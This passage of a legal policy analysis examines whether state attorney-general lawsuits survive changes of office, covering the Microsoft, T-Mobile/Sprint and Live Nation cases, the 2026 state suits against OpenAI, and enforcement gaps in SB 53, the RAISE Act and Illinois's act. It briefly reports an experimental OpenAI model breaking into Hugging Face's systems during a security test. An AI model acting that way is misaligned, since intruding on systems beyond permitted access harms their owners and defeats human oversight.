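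Eighteen states then had to decide whether to accept the proposal. Iowa's AG, Tom Miller, led their working group, according to eWeek's *Nine States Go Separate Way*, and Lockyer urged the others to study every word first. Several states pressed for changes, and Microsoft (2001) acknowledged making some at their request. Michigan's AG cited these changes as a reason to sign, according to InternetNews' *States Split Over Microsoft Settlement*. On 6 November New York and eight other states accepted the revised deal. The other nine and the District of Columbia refused it.

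Neither party nor turnover explains this split. Each group of nine had seven Democratic AGs and two Republicans. AGs who had inherited the case were in office in three of the nine states that settled (New York, Michigan and North Carolina) and four of the nine that went on (California, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Utah). Spitzer did take New York out of the case, but almost three years after he inherited it, and together with six AGs who had been in office since before the suit began.

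The holdouts had lost a lead state and the Justice Department within a week. California took over much of their role. While the parties were still in mediation, Lockyer had hired Brendan Sullivan, a well-known Washington trial lawyer, "for the benefit of the litigating states", as eWeek reported. The judge also accommodated the holdouts by setting up two tracks, one to review the settlement and another for the remaining lawsuit, according to Fox News. Lawyers following the case expected some holdouts to give in. Three weeks later, the holdouts had become more entrenched despite letters and calls from Microsoft's allies, according to *Nine states still solid against accepting Microsoft antitrust settlement* (2001), an Associated Press report carried by News On 6.

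The holdout states gained very little by continuing the case. Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that in November 2002 the judge approved the federal settlement and ruled that the holdouts had to accept essentially the same terms. Seven of the nine accepted them. According to the Southeast Missourian, Microsoft was to pay $25 million in legal costs for the states that had continued, compared with $10 million for the nine that had settled a year earlier. The $25 million compensated the states' offices for their work, and none of it went to computer buyers. It was well above what the holdouts had spent out of pocket, because the law calculates such costs at private lawyers' rates.

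Massachusetts and West Virginia appealed. West Virginia settled in 2003, Massachusetts continued alone, and a federal appeals court rejected its appeal in June 2004. A single state can therefore keep a case alive for a long time, though Massachusetts only had to argue an appeal, not pay for another trial. The states probably influenced the result most during the four days in November 2001 when Microsoft still hoped to satisfy all eighteen, and the nine that settled also benefited from the revisions made then.

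### T-Mobile and Sprint, 2019 and 2020

The coalition that tried to stop T-Mobile's $26 billion merger with Sprint lost members without any change of attorney general. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Justice Department approved the deal in July 2019 on condition that the companies sell Sprint's prepaid business and other assets to DISH Network, which was supposed to build a new national mobile network. Five states joined that agreement. New York and California led a group that sued to block the merger because they doubted that DISH could or would build the network.

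Mississippi, Colorado, Nevada and Texas left the suit that autumn, each after the companies made commitments on matters such as local coverage, prices or jobs. In all four states, the attorney general who settled was the one who had joined the suit. Jim Hood of Mississippi, who had also sued Google, was three months from leaving office when he settled.

Thirteen states and the District of Columbia took the case to trial and lost in February 2020, when Judge Victor Marrero refused to block the merger. The four states that had left early kept the commitments they had obtained from the companies.

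A defendant doesn't have to wait for an election to make this kind of offer, and it can approach the AGs one by one. A new cell tower or call centre costs a large company little compared with a merger, and an AG can present it to voters as a success.

### Live Nation, 2024 to 2026

The Justice Department, 29 states and the District of Columbia sued Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster in May 2024, and the Justice Department later announced that ten more states had joined. They accused Live Nation of using its control of venues and tours to keep Ticketmaster dominant, and wanted a court to separate the two businesses. NAAG lists eleven offices as leading the case, including those of California, New York, Texas, Florida and Tennessee.

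The trial began on 2 March 2026. A week later the Justice Department, which the states had been relying on as a partner, settled. Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, give up control of 13 venues, cap some ticketing fees at 15% and set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said the agreement had been hidden from the states until the last minute and called it "a terrible deal", according to OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026).

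More than two dozen attorneys general asked for a mistrial. Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation Judge Orders Settlement Talks With States* reported that Judge Arun Subramanian told them to negotiate instead and ordered Live Nation's chief executive to stay in New York for the talks. A lawyer for the District told the judge that Texas, Florida and Louisiana had not yet decided what to do, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Live Nation Faces ‘Fed Up’ States After 16 Years of Battles* (2026) reported that after several days of talks, only six states had taken the federal deal. The three undecided states went on with the trial.

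The six were Arkansas, Iowa, Mississippi, Nebraska, Oklahoma and South Dakota. None was a lead state and four had joined late, so they had probably invested less in the case than most. All six had Republican AGs and the deal came from a Republican administration, but thirteen other Republican AGs turned it down. Iowa's AG, Brenna Bird, presented her exit as a win, saying the settlement made the market fairer and would lower ticket prices (Iowa Attorney General).

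This case is a better test of handovers than any of the single-state suits. Between the filing and the verdict, ten of the forty offices got a new attorney general: Florida, New Jersey, North Carolina, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Utah, Virginia, Washington, West Virginia and Wyoming. All ten stayed in the case. Six other states settled, each under the same attorney general who had joined the case. The numbers are small, and if six of the forty offices had left at random, there would still have been about a 15% chance that all ten stayed. But they don't support the idea that successors are the ones who drop out.

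Two of the ten changed party, and both were lead states. Pennsylvania's office passed from a Democrat to Republican Dave Sunday in January 2025, and the state was among those that rejected the federal deal the day it was announced. Jay Jones took over Virginia's office from a Republican six weeks before the trial and kept the state in the case while his office was reviewing all its litigation. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones and Coalition of States Win Trial* celebrated the verdict but did not mention that his predecessor had joined the suit.

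The states coped with losing their biggest partner much as the Microsoft holdouts had. They hired outside trial lawyers during a short recess, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. Karabinus reports that AG offices then led five of the trial's six weeks. On 15 April the jury found for the states on every claim and found that Ticketmaster had overcharged fans by $1.72 a ticket. Tennessee's Republican AG, Jonathan Skrmetti, credited a "relentless bipartisan coalition" and said a break-up was "absolutely on the table" (Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition of States Win Trial Against Live Nation* (2026)).

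It is still uncertain how much the states that won at trial have gained. Live Nation estimates the damages at under $150 million, which the law would triple to less than $450 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation and Ticketmaster ask court to throw out monopoly verdict*. That could be much more than the federal fund. A break-up would matter far more than the money, but Paul, Weiss points out that courts rarely order one in cases about a company's conduct. Live Nation has also asked the judge to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. If he does either, the six states that settled may end up better off than the states that won at trial.

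*Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the judge had not ruled on those requests or on the federal settlement. If the verdict stands, the trial over remedies could begin in February 2027. By then at least eight of the 34 offices still in the case will have a new attorney general, including the lead states Texas and Colorado. Some of the new attorneys general will have to decide within weeks how hard to press for a break-up their predecessors asked for.

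### How often both parties take part

Large multistate cases against companies are almost necessarily bipartisan. The 2019 Good Jobs First report on 644 multistate cases since 2000 draws mostly on Paul Nolette's database, according to Open Casebook. At least 260 of the cases involved a majority of the states, and 172 involved 40 or more. Neither party held close to 40 attorney-general offices in that period, so all 172 coalitions must have included both parties.

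At least 27% of the cases were therefore bipartisan. The true share must be higher, because smaller groups are often mixed too. Two Democratic offices (Connecticut and New York) and two Republican ones (Indiana and Texas) led a 2021 settlement over a data breach at a medical debt collector. Good Jobs First says AGs of both parties frequently share the lead, although New York and California, which have long had Democratic AGs, lead most often.

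These figures are seven years old, and no newer count of the bipartisan share seems to exist. They also can't show how often states leave a case before it settles.

The partisan split is much wider in multistate suits against the federal government. Ballotpedia's *Multistate lawsuits against the federal government during the Trump administration, 2017-2021* counts at least 156 of these suits.

### Whether the states leave together

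How much a coalition protects a case depends on whether its members tend to drop out at the same time. Suppose five states are suing the camera firm, and each has a 40% chance of dropping out after the next election. If they decide independently, the chance that all five leave is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. If whatever drives one state out drives out the others too, it is 40%, and the coalition gives no more protection than a single state would.

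Real elections fall in between. Suppose that one election in three brings in AGs hostile to the case, and each state then leaves with probability 0.8. After other elections, the probability is 0.2. Each state's overall chance of leaving is still 40%, but all five leave about 11% of the time. Even without any coordination among the states, that is about ten times the risk if they left independently.

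The picture changes if the case needs more than one state to survive, for instance because a trial is expensive.

| How the states decide | All five leave | Fewer than three stay |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 32% |
| With a hostile election one time in three | 11% | 35% |
| All together | 40% | 40% |

Independent partners make a case much safer if one state can carry it alone, but a case that needs three of the five is barely safer than one brought by a single state, whichever assumption is right. Massachusetts could argue its Microsoft appeal alone, but a trial takes more resources. In 2026 eight AGs won an early order against the merger of the broadcasters Nexstar and Tegna without federal help. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that another twelve sued to stop Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery and settled for commitments about the company's conduct,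 such as releasing 30 films a year in cinemas. A coalition evidently doesn't need thirty members, but these states included some of the largest offices.

AG offices tend to change party together. Those that switched in November 2026 all switched in the same direction, and New York and California had moved together in the election before the Microsoft handovers. But even a strong swing reaches only some of the states in a coalition. Adam Piper of the Republican AGs' association told NPR that 2026 was his party's worst election since 1974, yet only five of 51 offices switched. A lead group with members from both parties has further protection, because a swing that makes one party's AGs less interested in a case may make the other party's AGs more interested.

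A change of party in the office hurts the coalition only if the state then leaves the case. The offices of New York, California, Utah, Pennsylvania and Virginia changed party during the Microsoft and Live Nation cases, and none left when the new attorney general took over. If each office had independently had a 40% chance of leaving, all five would have stayed only about 8% of the time. At 20%, all five would have stayed about a third of the time, so the record is consistent with a real but smaller risk. Both cases were also popular and well advanced when the new attorneys general arrived, which would not be true of an obscure investigation.

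When states did leave in groups, they left after federal settlements. Nine of the 18 remaining states left the Microsoft case on one day, and six of 39 left the Live Nation case within about a week, because they had all received the same offer at the same time. In cases against companies, a federal settlement is a better example of states leaving together than an election is, and even then at least half of them stayed. The 40% figure fits much better for a one-party coalition suing the federal government, because all its members lose their reason to sue at once when a president of their own party takes office and reverses the policy.

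## The cases that change hands in January 2027

In October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas and Texas, all Republicans, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Democrats take over all three cases in January 2027. Each state is suing alone in its own courts, so no co-plaintiff can carry on a claim if the new attorney general loses interest. These cases are the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether a suit against an AI developer survives a change of party.

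### Who takes over

Democrats gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026. From January they will hold 29 of 51 offices, according to Legal 500. Nathan Johnson, a state senator from Dallas, won in Texas by 52.4% to 45.9% (CBS News, *Nathan Johnson on victory in Texas AG race, plans for taking office*). Ken Paxton had given up the office to run for the US Senate, and lost that race.

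In Kansas, the former police officer Chris Mann beat the sitting attorney general, Kris Kobach, by a little over one percentage point. Kobach had beaten him by nearly the same margin four years earlier, according to KMUW's *Conservative crusader Kris Kobach loses Kansas attorney general seat* (2026). In Iowa, the labour lawyer Nate Willems beat Brenna Bird, who had served one term.

Eight other states will get a new AG from the same party as the last one: Democrats in Colorado, Michigan, Nevada and Rhode Island, and Republicans in Alabama, Oklahoma, South Carolina and South Dakota. NPR reports that Alaska's incoming Democratic governor has announced his choice for AG, an office that Republicans have controlled. That will probably be a sixth change of party, though it isn't included in counts of the election results.

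### From a letter to eight lawsuits

On 29 April 2026 Bird's chief deputy asked Iowa's Executive Council, a group of senior elected officials, for permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026) recommends a contingent fee, under which the firm is paid only if the state recovers money. It describes the potential claims as "novel and complex" and says that no court has yet issued a final judgment on such claims.

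In July an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird responded by leading a letter from 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect any employee who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them responsibly. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office, lists the members. Seven of the 15 offices will have a new AG in 2027: Alabama, Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas.

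Of those seven, only Iowa, Kansas and Texas appear to have gone on to sue. If the other four opened investigations after the letter, those investigations could end unnoticed.

On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. Arizona's Kris Mayes was the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general. Reuters called this the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Florida had filed the first state suit in June, and Texas filed its own on 23 October.

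Bird explained that suing separately lets each attorney general use their own state's consumer-fraud law. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, wanted Nebraska parents on the jury, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026).

| State | Sued OpenAI | AG who sued | AG from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 2026 | James Uthmeier (R) | No change |
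| Iowa | 14 October | Brenna Bird (R) | Nate Willems (D) |
| Kansas | 14 October | Kris Kobach (R) | Chris Mann (D) |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | One Democrat, five Republicans | No change |
| Texas | 23 October | Ken Paxton (R) | Nathan Johnson (D) |
| California | Mid-November | Rob Bonta (D) | No change |

The eight states' main claims are that OpenAI broke consumer-protection laws by misleading people about how safe ChatGPT is, and that it created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Most of the alleged harm involves children and vulnerable adults who, the states say, were encouraged by the chatbot to hurt themselves or others.

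The suits differ by state. Nebraska also relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, and West Virginia sued eight OpenAI companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face hack, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, so their suits concern OpenAI's testing as well as its chatbot.

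The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. They also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Some ask for the deletion of minors' personal data.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls and other protections for young users. The company also offered to work with the states on "realistic" AI policies, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). That suggests it is open to negotiation. It also has a commercial reason to negotiate, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and investors will want to know what these suits could cost.

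### The demand about self-improving models

Beyond chatbots, the states want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Arkansas also wants a halt to the "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", Engadget reports. If the courts agreed, state judges would decide when OpenAI could continue part of its research.

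This is probably the hardest remedy to win. Consumer-protection law deals mainly with what a company tells its customers, so the natural remedy is an order to stop calling ChatGPT safe. The nuisance claim fits better, because a judge can order a defendant to stop an activity that endangers the public. But a state would have to show that developing such models threatens its residents, and the judge would need a test for alignment, which researchers have not agreed on.

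A successor could easily trade this demand for something else. Contingent fees make that more likely, because lawyers paid from the money recovered earn nothing from a limit on research. Suppose, using invented figures, that Iowa's private firm would receive 20% of any payment, and OpenAI offers either $50 million with new protections for children, or $20 million with those protections and limits on self-improving models. The firm would earn $10 million from the first offer and $4 million from the second. The AG makes the final decision, but the firm would advise on it.

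OpenAI has also taken voluntary steps that a successor could cite as a reason to settle. In August it announced that it would slow development of its most advanced models, and in September it signed a safety pact organised by the White House. According to Engadget, it is unclear whether either step has made OpenAI's development process safer. Jerry Brown gave a similar reason when he dropped California's suit against the carmakers, though he could point to binding federal rules.

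Willems or Mann could therefore continue the suit and win protections for children, but drop the only demand that concerns the most advanced models. The suit would still count as continuity in a tally of surviving cases.

### What the successors have said

None of the three successors appears to have said publicly what he will do with the OpenAI suit. But all of them have talked about the kinds of cases they want to bring, and their statements mostly suggest they would continue it.

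Willems promised to rebuild Iowa's consumer protection division and create a unit to enforce wage laws, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Election Results* (2026). His campaign manager accused Bird of pursuing "partisan causes and lawsuits" instead of "greedy corporations that cheat Iowans", as quoted in Radio Iowa's *Iowa A.G. Bird says she's in tough race for second term* (2026). That criticism would be awkward to apply to the OpenAI and TikTok cases Willems inherits, because both are suits against corporations for consumer fraud.

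Willems has acknowledged that rebuilding the office will require more resources. If the contingent-fee arrangement is in place, he can continue the OpenAI case cheaply. But Bird cited her technology cases in her campaign against him, and he may prefer to spend staff time on wage theft and pollution, issues he chose himself.

Mann says he will not litigate on the basis of a political agenda. KCUR's *Democrat Chris Mann builds lead in Kansas Attorney General race* (2026) contrasts that promise with Kobach's suits over federal policy and challenges to gender policies in schools, so the promise probably does not refer to OpenAI. Mann also wants to make consumer fraud a major priority. He spoke of educating people and pursuing "bad actors", and noted that victims in Kansas lost $30 million in the first half of 2026. That sounds more like work against scams than years of litigation over how a chatbot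 works. But Legal 500 reports that he campaigned against companies that use personal data to set individual prices, so he is at least willing to confront businesses over technology.

Johnson has said more than the other two. He told Texas Standard that he plans to return the Texas office to consumer protection and competitive markets (*Texas’ new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection*, 2026). He has also called some of Paxton's suits frivolous and "done for political stunts", but did not list them in those remarks. He intends to scrutinise Paxton's tenure, according to Klibanoff's *Q&A* (2026).

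Paxton's suit against OpenAI could fall into either category. He brought it under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, an ordinary consumer-protection law. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reproduces his announcement, which ranges from mass shootings to professionals embarrassed by the chatbot's mistakes. He also sued Altman personally. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* says he filed on a Friday, which was eleven days before his Senate election. Johnson could reasonably think the timing was political and the claim still worth pursuing.

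According to Legal 500, Texas may continue its competition cases against major technology companies. Johnson has promised to audit the state's consumer-protection and competition laws in his first month, with a focus on pricing algorithms. Unlike the review Jay Jones began in Virginia, this audit does not cover pending suits.

Staffing may matter as much as Johnson's intentions. He told Texas Standard that the way Paxton ran the office had "chased out a lot of good people" and that he would have to hire replacements. Johnson had just won an election by criticising Paxton, so he is not a neutral source. But if he is right, Texas doesn't fit James Tierney's account, in which permanent lawyers carry cases from one AG to the next. The OpenAI suit was barely two months old at the handover, so the office could lose most of what it knew about the case if one or two people left.

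Paxton is also changing what Johnson inherits. Before leaving, he moved to drop more than a dozen controversial lawsuits, according to The New York Sun's *Texas Incoming AG Lays Out Plans*. It is unclear whether any involve technology companies. An outgoing AG may prefer to end a case himself rather than let an opponent settle or publicly repudiate it. A study that counted only the cases successors dropped would miss these suits, even though the handover probably ended them.

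All three successors will probably keep their OpenAI suits at first. Mayes and Bonta, both Democrats, are suing the same company, so continuing would not mean adopting a Republican cause. A new AG who dropped a case about harm to children would also have to explain that to voters, and Mann won by only about one point. All three may lack enthusiasm for the suits, though. The incoming AGs who have talked about AI have mostly talked about prices. Michigan's, for example, wants to write rules on AI-driven pricing within his first 100 days. Their plans include little about safety tests for advanced models.

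### California's suit has no handover

In mid-November, less than two weeks after winning another term, Bonta sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit is therefore much closer to the purpose of SB 53 than the October suits, which mainly concern people who talked to the chatbot.

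The opening summary of Bonta's announcement names no statute, so it does not settle whether the suit relies on SB 53. The allegations would fit older California law. The AG can sue over a public nuisance, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. The maximum penalty under that law depends on how a judge counts violations. It would be $2.5 billion if each of a million misled users counted as one violation, but a few thousand dollars if each hacking incident did.

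The choice between the two laws would also matter if a later AG abandoned the case. Only the AG can sue for penalties under SB 53, but local prosecutors can also sue under the unfair competition law. A district attorney could therefore bring a similar case under that law if the limitation period had not run out.

The new AGs may also be tempted by Bonta's suit to leave the issue of model testing to California, as members of a coalition can let other states do the work. If Bonta wins an order on how the company tests its models, Iowans will benefit whether or not Willems asked for one.

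### What to look for in the 2027 court files

Some filings, such as notices of a new AG's name or a new staff lawyer, will appear whatever the successors want. A company in OpenAI's position usually files a motion to dismiss early, and the state's response will probably be the first document that shows what the successors intend.

| Outcome | Filings that would show it | Other possible explanation |
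|---|---|---|
| Continuation | A full brief against dismissal; demands for documents; a request for a trial date | Staff may be doing routine work that the AG has not reviewed |
| Narrowing | An amended complaint without the nuisance claim, the demand about self-improving models or, in Texas, the claims against Altman | A judge may have ruled against that part of the case |
| Settlement | A proposed consent judgment, or a dismissal with prejudice after an announced agreement | Most other states may have accepted the same terms |
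| Dismissal | A notice that ends the case without payment or promises | The state may plan to refile or join a larger suit |
| Neglect | Repeated delays that the state does not oppose; private lawyers who withdraw and are not replaced | The parties may be negotiating |

Willems and Johnson could drop their suits without a judge's permission. Iowa's rules allow that until ten days before trial, and Texas's until the plaintiff has presented its main evidence. Kansas follows the federal pattern, so Mann could do so only until OpenAI files an answer.

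A nationwide settlement is another plausible outcome. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offered $17 billion to resolve the states' suits over children's safety. Barnes and Atterbury report in *Texas lost its grip on the conservative legal world* that Florida's Uthmeier rejected the deal and is the only AG still fighting the company. If OpenAI makes a similar offer and nearly every state accepts, Willems and Mann's acceptance will be weak evidence of how they treat inherited cases. The terms would be better evidence, especially whether the final agreement addresses self-improving models.

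The eight October suits also provide a comparison group, which earlier handovers lacked. The states sued the same company on the same day with similar claims, and all but Iowa and Kansas keep the AG who filed. If two of the eight drop their suits in 2027 for reasons unrelated to the change of AG, the chance that those two are Iowa and Kansas is 1 in 28, or just under 4%. Exits by exactly those two states would therefore be fairly strong evidence for the officer view. If only one state drops out, there is a 25% chance that it is Iowa or Kansas even if the change of AG has no effect, so its exit would be very weak evidence.

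Even the stronger result would leave open whether the change of attorney general or the change of party explained it, because Iowa and Kansas are changing both, and none of the eight states changing only the attorney general appears to have sued OpenAI.

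## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave to one officer

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a safety law for companies that build the most advanced AI models, and in all three states only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. New York and Illinois also let a second agency fine companies, but only over registration. In California the attorney general probably has one year to sue, so for most violations that one attorney general ignores, the deadline will pass before a successor can act.

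### Who can act on each breach

SB 53 defines a large developer as a company with more than $500 million in revenue that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to publish and follow safety protocols, called a "frontier AI framework." A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping human control.

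Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and normally send the state a summary about models they use internally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

| Breach by a large developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing safety documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements or a broken framework | AG | AG | AG |
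| No independent audit | No such duty | No such duty | AG, from 2028 |
| No registration, or false details in it | No such duty | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Retaliation against a whistleblower | The employee | No rule in the act | The employee, under an older law |

California's AG can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on how serious it is. Companies send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but cannot fine anyone under the act. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. If the AG does nothing about an incident, the public may learn of it only through the anonymised totals that the office must publish each year from January 2027.

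Employees are the only private parties who can sue under SB 53. If staff who work on critical safety risks tell the AG, a federal authority or a senior colleague about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), she can win only a court order and her lawyers' fees, although the act preserves any claims she has under other laws.

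A whistleblower's suit protects her job but does not enforce the safety duty. A judge could order the company to take her back, but could not fine it for the violation she reported. The case might still bring out evidence the AG had ignored. The AG must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual report on the employee reports the office has reviewed. A successor with no interest in AI would still have to produce it, and a year with forty employee reports and no lawsuits would invite questions.

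Some of SB 53's duties carry no penalty. Smaller companies that train frontier models must publish a basic report about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The AG or a local prosecutor might be able to sue these smaller companies under California's unfair competition law, which allows suits over business practices that break another statute. No court appears to have decided whether that law can be used to enforce SB 53.

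What an AG can enforce also depends on what the company chose to promise. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compares two of the company's safety documents. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Its older Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development once a model reaches critical capabilities in certain fields, a commitment the group did not find in the newer document. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the newer one says only that the company "may" seek their input. Even a determined AG would struggle to penalise a company for skipping an optional step. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

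### New York's second agency

New York first planned a larger role for its attorney general. The original RAISE Act would have given the AG access to companies' unredacted safety plans, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original act also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, Morrison Foerster reports. Companies will send their reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

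The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, lets the new office write regulations, including new reporting requirements, and a new attorney general cannot repeal them. But the office can impose penalties only over the disclosure statement that each large developer must file every two years, with its addresses, main owners and contact people, and over the developer's share of the office's costs. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department as having broad powers to make rules and enforce them, but the amended text gives much stronger support for the rulemaking claim than for the enforcement claim.

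The office can fine a company $1,000 a day, after a hearing, for a missing or false statement. A company that refused to file for a whole year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Only the attorney general could seek a penalty if the company ignored its own safety framework.

The second agency may make enforcement harder. Companies must report a critical safety incident to the new office within 72 hours, but the office only has to consider passing the report on to the AG. An AG who wants to enforce the act may therefore not hear of an incident unless the office shares it. The AG could use an investigative subpoena, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation. If the office passed on 80% of serious cases and the AG pursued 80% of those, the state would pursue only 64% of all serious cases.

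The office does offer some continuity. The governor appoints the superintendent who runs the department, so a new AG does not choose its leadership. Developers pay for the office's work, and its staff can keep building knowledge of the companies when the AG changes. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, which could show that violations were accumulating without lawsuits.

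The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. An employee would have to rely on New York's general employment law.

### Illinois as a third enforcer

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The law largely copies SB 53 and the RAISE Act. All three cover developers whose models are available to people in the state, which, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, means practically every major frontier developer in the world.

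The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same maximum penalties as New York's law, and only Illinois's AG can sue for them. One misleading statement on a company's website could cost it up to $1 million each in California, New York and Illinois, or $3 million in total. A repeat could cost up to $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states. If California's AG did nothing about the repeat, the company would still risk $6 million of the possible $7 million.

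Illinois makes neglected enforcement harder to hide. Companies must report incidents to both the AG and the state's emergency management agency, and both must review the reports. Starting in 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit, so a finding that the company broke its framework would be public even if the AG had never investigated. Penalties go into a fund connected with the AG's office, which gives a successor a small financial reason to enforce the act.

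The duties to publish a framework and have it audited, however, do not begin until January 2028, so Illinois cannot replace California on those points for another year. All three states also now have Democratic AGs and elect them in the same years, so one bad election for Democrats could change all three offices.

An AG has little financial reason to enforce any of these laws. Big settlements help fund many consumer-protection divisions, but an SB 53 suit over a single violation can bring in at most $1 million. Fighting a large AI company in court could easily cost more than that, so the office could lose money even if it were certain to win. A successor who dropped such a case would save part of the budget.

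The penalties could be larger if courts count each day of noncompliance as a separate violation. None of the three acts specifies whether a company that ignores its framework every day for a month has committed one violation or thirty. In California, the penalty could reach $1 million under the first reading and $30 million under the second.

### How quickly unfiled claims expire

None of the three acts sets its own limitation period, so the states' general rules probably apply. The California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 340* allows one year for a suit over a statutory "penalty to the people of this state", which seems to describe SB 53's penalty exactly. California's three-year limit for other liabilities created by statute excludes penalties, according to the text reproduced in the Legislature's *CA AB287*.

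The California Legislature can allow more time, as it did in *Labor Code section 6651*, which gives the state three years to collect certain workplace-safety penalties despite section 340. SB 53 has no similar clause. In *Pineda v. Bank of America*, a case about unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court also treated one year as the default for penalties that individuals claim.

No court appears to have ruled on the time limit for suing under SB 53. A judge might count the time only from when the AG could have discovered the violation, which would help with violations that a company hid. But the safer assumption is that the AG has one year from the violation itself.

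New York probably allows its attorney general three years to sue. In *People v. Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC* (2018), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, applied a three-year rule for liabilities and penalties "created or imposed by statute" to the Martin Act, the securities law that Eliot Spitzer had used against Maurice Greenberg. The attorney general had sued the bank in November 2012 over mortgage securities it issued in 2006 and 2007.

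A short time limit can bar claims before a new attorney general takes office. Unless the bank had signed a tolling agreement, the three-year limit for the last of those securities expired at the end of 2010, when Andrew Cuomo left the office. His successor, Eric Schneiderman, would then have lost every Martin Act claim over the securities by his first day, although nobody could be sure of that until the court ruled seven years later. In 2019 the legislature gave the AG six years for Martin Act suits and for suits over repeated fraud or illegality, but it has not done the same for penalties under the RAISE Act.

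Illinois generally allows two years for suits over statutory penalties. Its courts sometimes exempt the state from time limits when it enforces a public right, so the attorney general may have longer.

An AG who never enforces one of these laws leaves the successor with only the most recent violations. If the inaction lasts *T* years and the limit is *L* years, the violations of the first *T* − *L* years are gone by the handover. When violations are evenly spread and the company has signed no tolling agreement, the share that the successor has lost is

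1 − *L*/*T*,

or nothing if the limit is at least as long as the inaction. A successor also needs time to investigate, and the clock keeps running in the meantime. The table assumes that the previous AG did nothing for a full four-year term.

| Limit | Lost on the successor's first day | Lost if the successor sues a year later |
|---|---|---|
| One year (probably California) | 75% | 100% |
| Two years (perhaps Illinois) | 50% | 75% |
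| Three years (probably New York) | 25% | 50% |
| Four years | 0% | 25% |

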